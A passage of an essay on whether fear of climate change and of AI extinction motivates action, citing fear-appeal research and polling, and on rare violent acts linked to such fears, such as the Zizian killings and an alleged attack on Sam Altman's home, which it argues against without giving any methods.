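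Part of the conflict may come from what researchers count as anxiety. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* analysed the parts of a common questionnaire separately and found that action was linked mainly to the part about motivation and behaviour. Its link to the parts about distress and difficulty functioning was weaker and less consistent. This is to be expected, since people who say they are motivated to act are likely to do more. Most of these studies also surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that taking action makes people think and worry more about the climate.

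Experiments on fear messages separate cause from effect better. In a 1965 study, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students at Yale leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a map showing the campus health centre and a suggestion to work out when they could go. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who read a frightening leaflet without the map and suggestion. The more frightening leaflets changed attitudes more than the milder ones but didn't lead to more vaccinations. None of the students who got the map and suggestion without a frightening message got vaccinated, so students seem to have needed both some fear and a plan for acting on it.

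*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers on fear messages. On average the messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and the effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do what it recommended. Messages without that assurance generally didn't backfire. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* says that intense anxiety can sometimes paralyse people, but anxiety can motivate those who also have hope and ways of coping.

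Extinction is a much harder case than tetanus, because a student could get vaccinated in an afternoon, while most people have no obvious way to help make superintelligence safe. Still, the Quinnipiac poll gives little sign that the public has given up. In it, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, 47% wanted companies to slow development, and another 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate whether powerful systems were safe. But answering a poll takes even less effort than getting vaccinated, so these answers may not show that people would act. S-risks are harder still, because there are so few jobs or campaigns for people newly worried about them to join.

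### From fear to violence

A few people connected with these subjects have committed violence or are accused of it. The best known are the Zizians, a small group around a blogger called Ziz, who once belonged to the Bay Area community that grew up around LessWrong. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that investigators had linked the group to six deaths. The dead were a landlord in California, a couple in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's associates. None of the murder charges had come to trial by the end of 2025.

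Fear of AI doesn't explain these deaths well. According to the Associated Press, the group's goals were unclear, and its members wrote about radical veganism and gender identity as well as AI. Prosecutors alleged that the landlord's attacker killed him to stop him from testifying against tenants accused of stabbing him in 2022. The agent died in a shoot-out after a traffic stop.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 is closer to what the Effective Altruism Foundation had feared. A 25-year-old man set off a bomb in his car outside the clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism and said he had "nihilistic ideations". Federal prosecutors later described him as an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to bring people into existence. He seems to have taken a very bleak view of life literally and acted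 on it by himself.

But philosophers had argued that it would be better never to be born long before anyone wrote about s-risks, and a fertility clinic is an unlikely target for someone worried about digital minds. The FBI's public account didn't connect the attacker with research on AI or s-risks. News reports said a close friend of his had died a few weeks earlier. The case shows that extreme pessimism about life can accompany a terrible act, but it is weak evidence that essays on the long-term future cause violence.

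The clearest case involving AI came in April 2026, when San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document warning that AI threatened humanity with extinction. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis, and the two accounts could both be true. If the prosecutors are right, warnings about extinction at least gave him a reason and a target, though most people who hear them would never become violent.

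Attacks motivated by fear of AI catastrophe are extremely rare. If 38% of American adults are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, that is about 100 million people. Even if 100 of them attacked someone every year, far more than anyone has reported, the annual rate would be one in a million. The risk is probably higher among the few people who think about extinction constantly, but no survey is large enough to measure it. A low rate isn't completely reassuring, because a single attacker can kill many people, and an attack might lead the public to dismiss everyone who shares the attacker's fear.

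A person can believe that AI will probably kill everyone and still have good reasons not to hurt anybody. Killing an executive wouldn't stop a company with thousands of employees, let alone its competitors, and it would make a government less willing to listen to people worried about AI. Writers who describe the danger can say this too. *When severe violence becomes a script* notes that imitation is much better established for suicide than for other kinds of violence. Journalists would still be sensible not to make attackers famous or explain their methods.

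### Does isolation make it likelier?

The Zizians had fallen out with the community they came from. In 2019, sheriff's deputies arrested Ziz and three others during a protest at a retreat centre where CFAR was holding an event. After that, they mostly lived apart from their former friends. This isolation may have cut them off from people who could have talked them out of their more extreme ideas. But their behaviour had already alarmed others, so it may have caused the isolation rather than resulted from it.

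Open discussion doesn't reliably prevent violence either. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted in a public online chat run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. People with extreme views can also find one another online and discuss those views freely without ever hearing a good objection, which may be little better than being isolated.

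Contact with people who take the fear seriously but disagree with the conclusion probably helps. The research on suicide supports this only indirectly, because the people asking about suicide were usually professionals who knew how to respond. A campaign group or research institute could still apply it by asking frightened members how they are coping and making clear that they can admit to a violent thought and get help.
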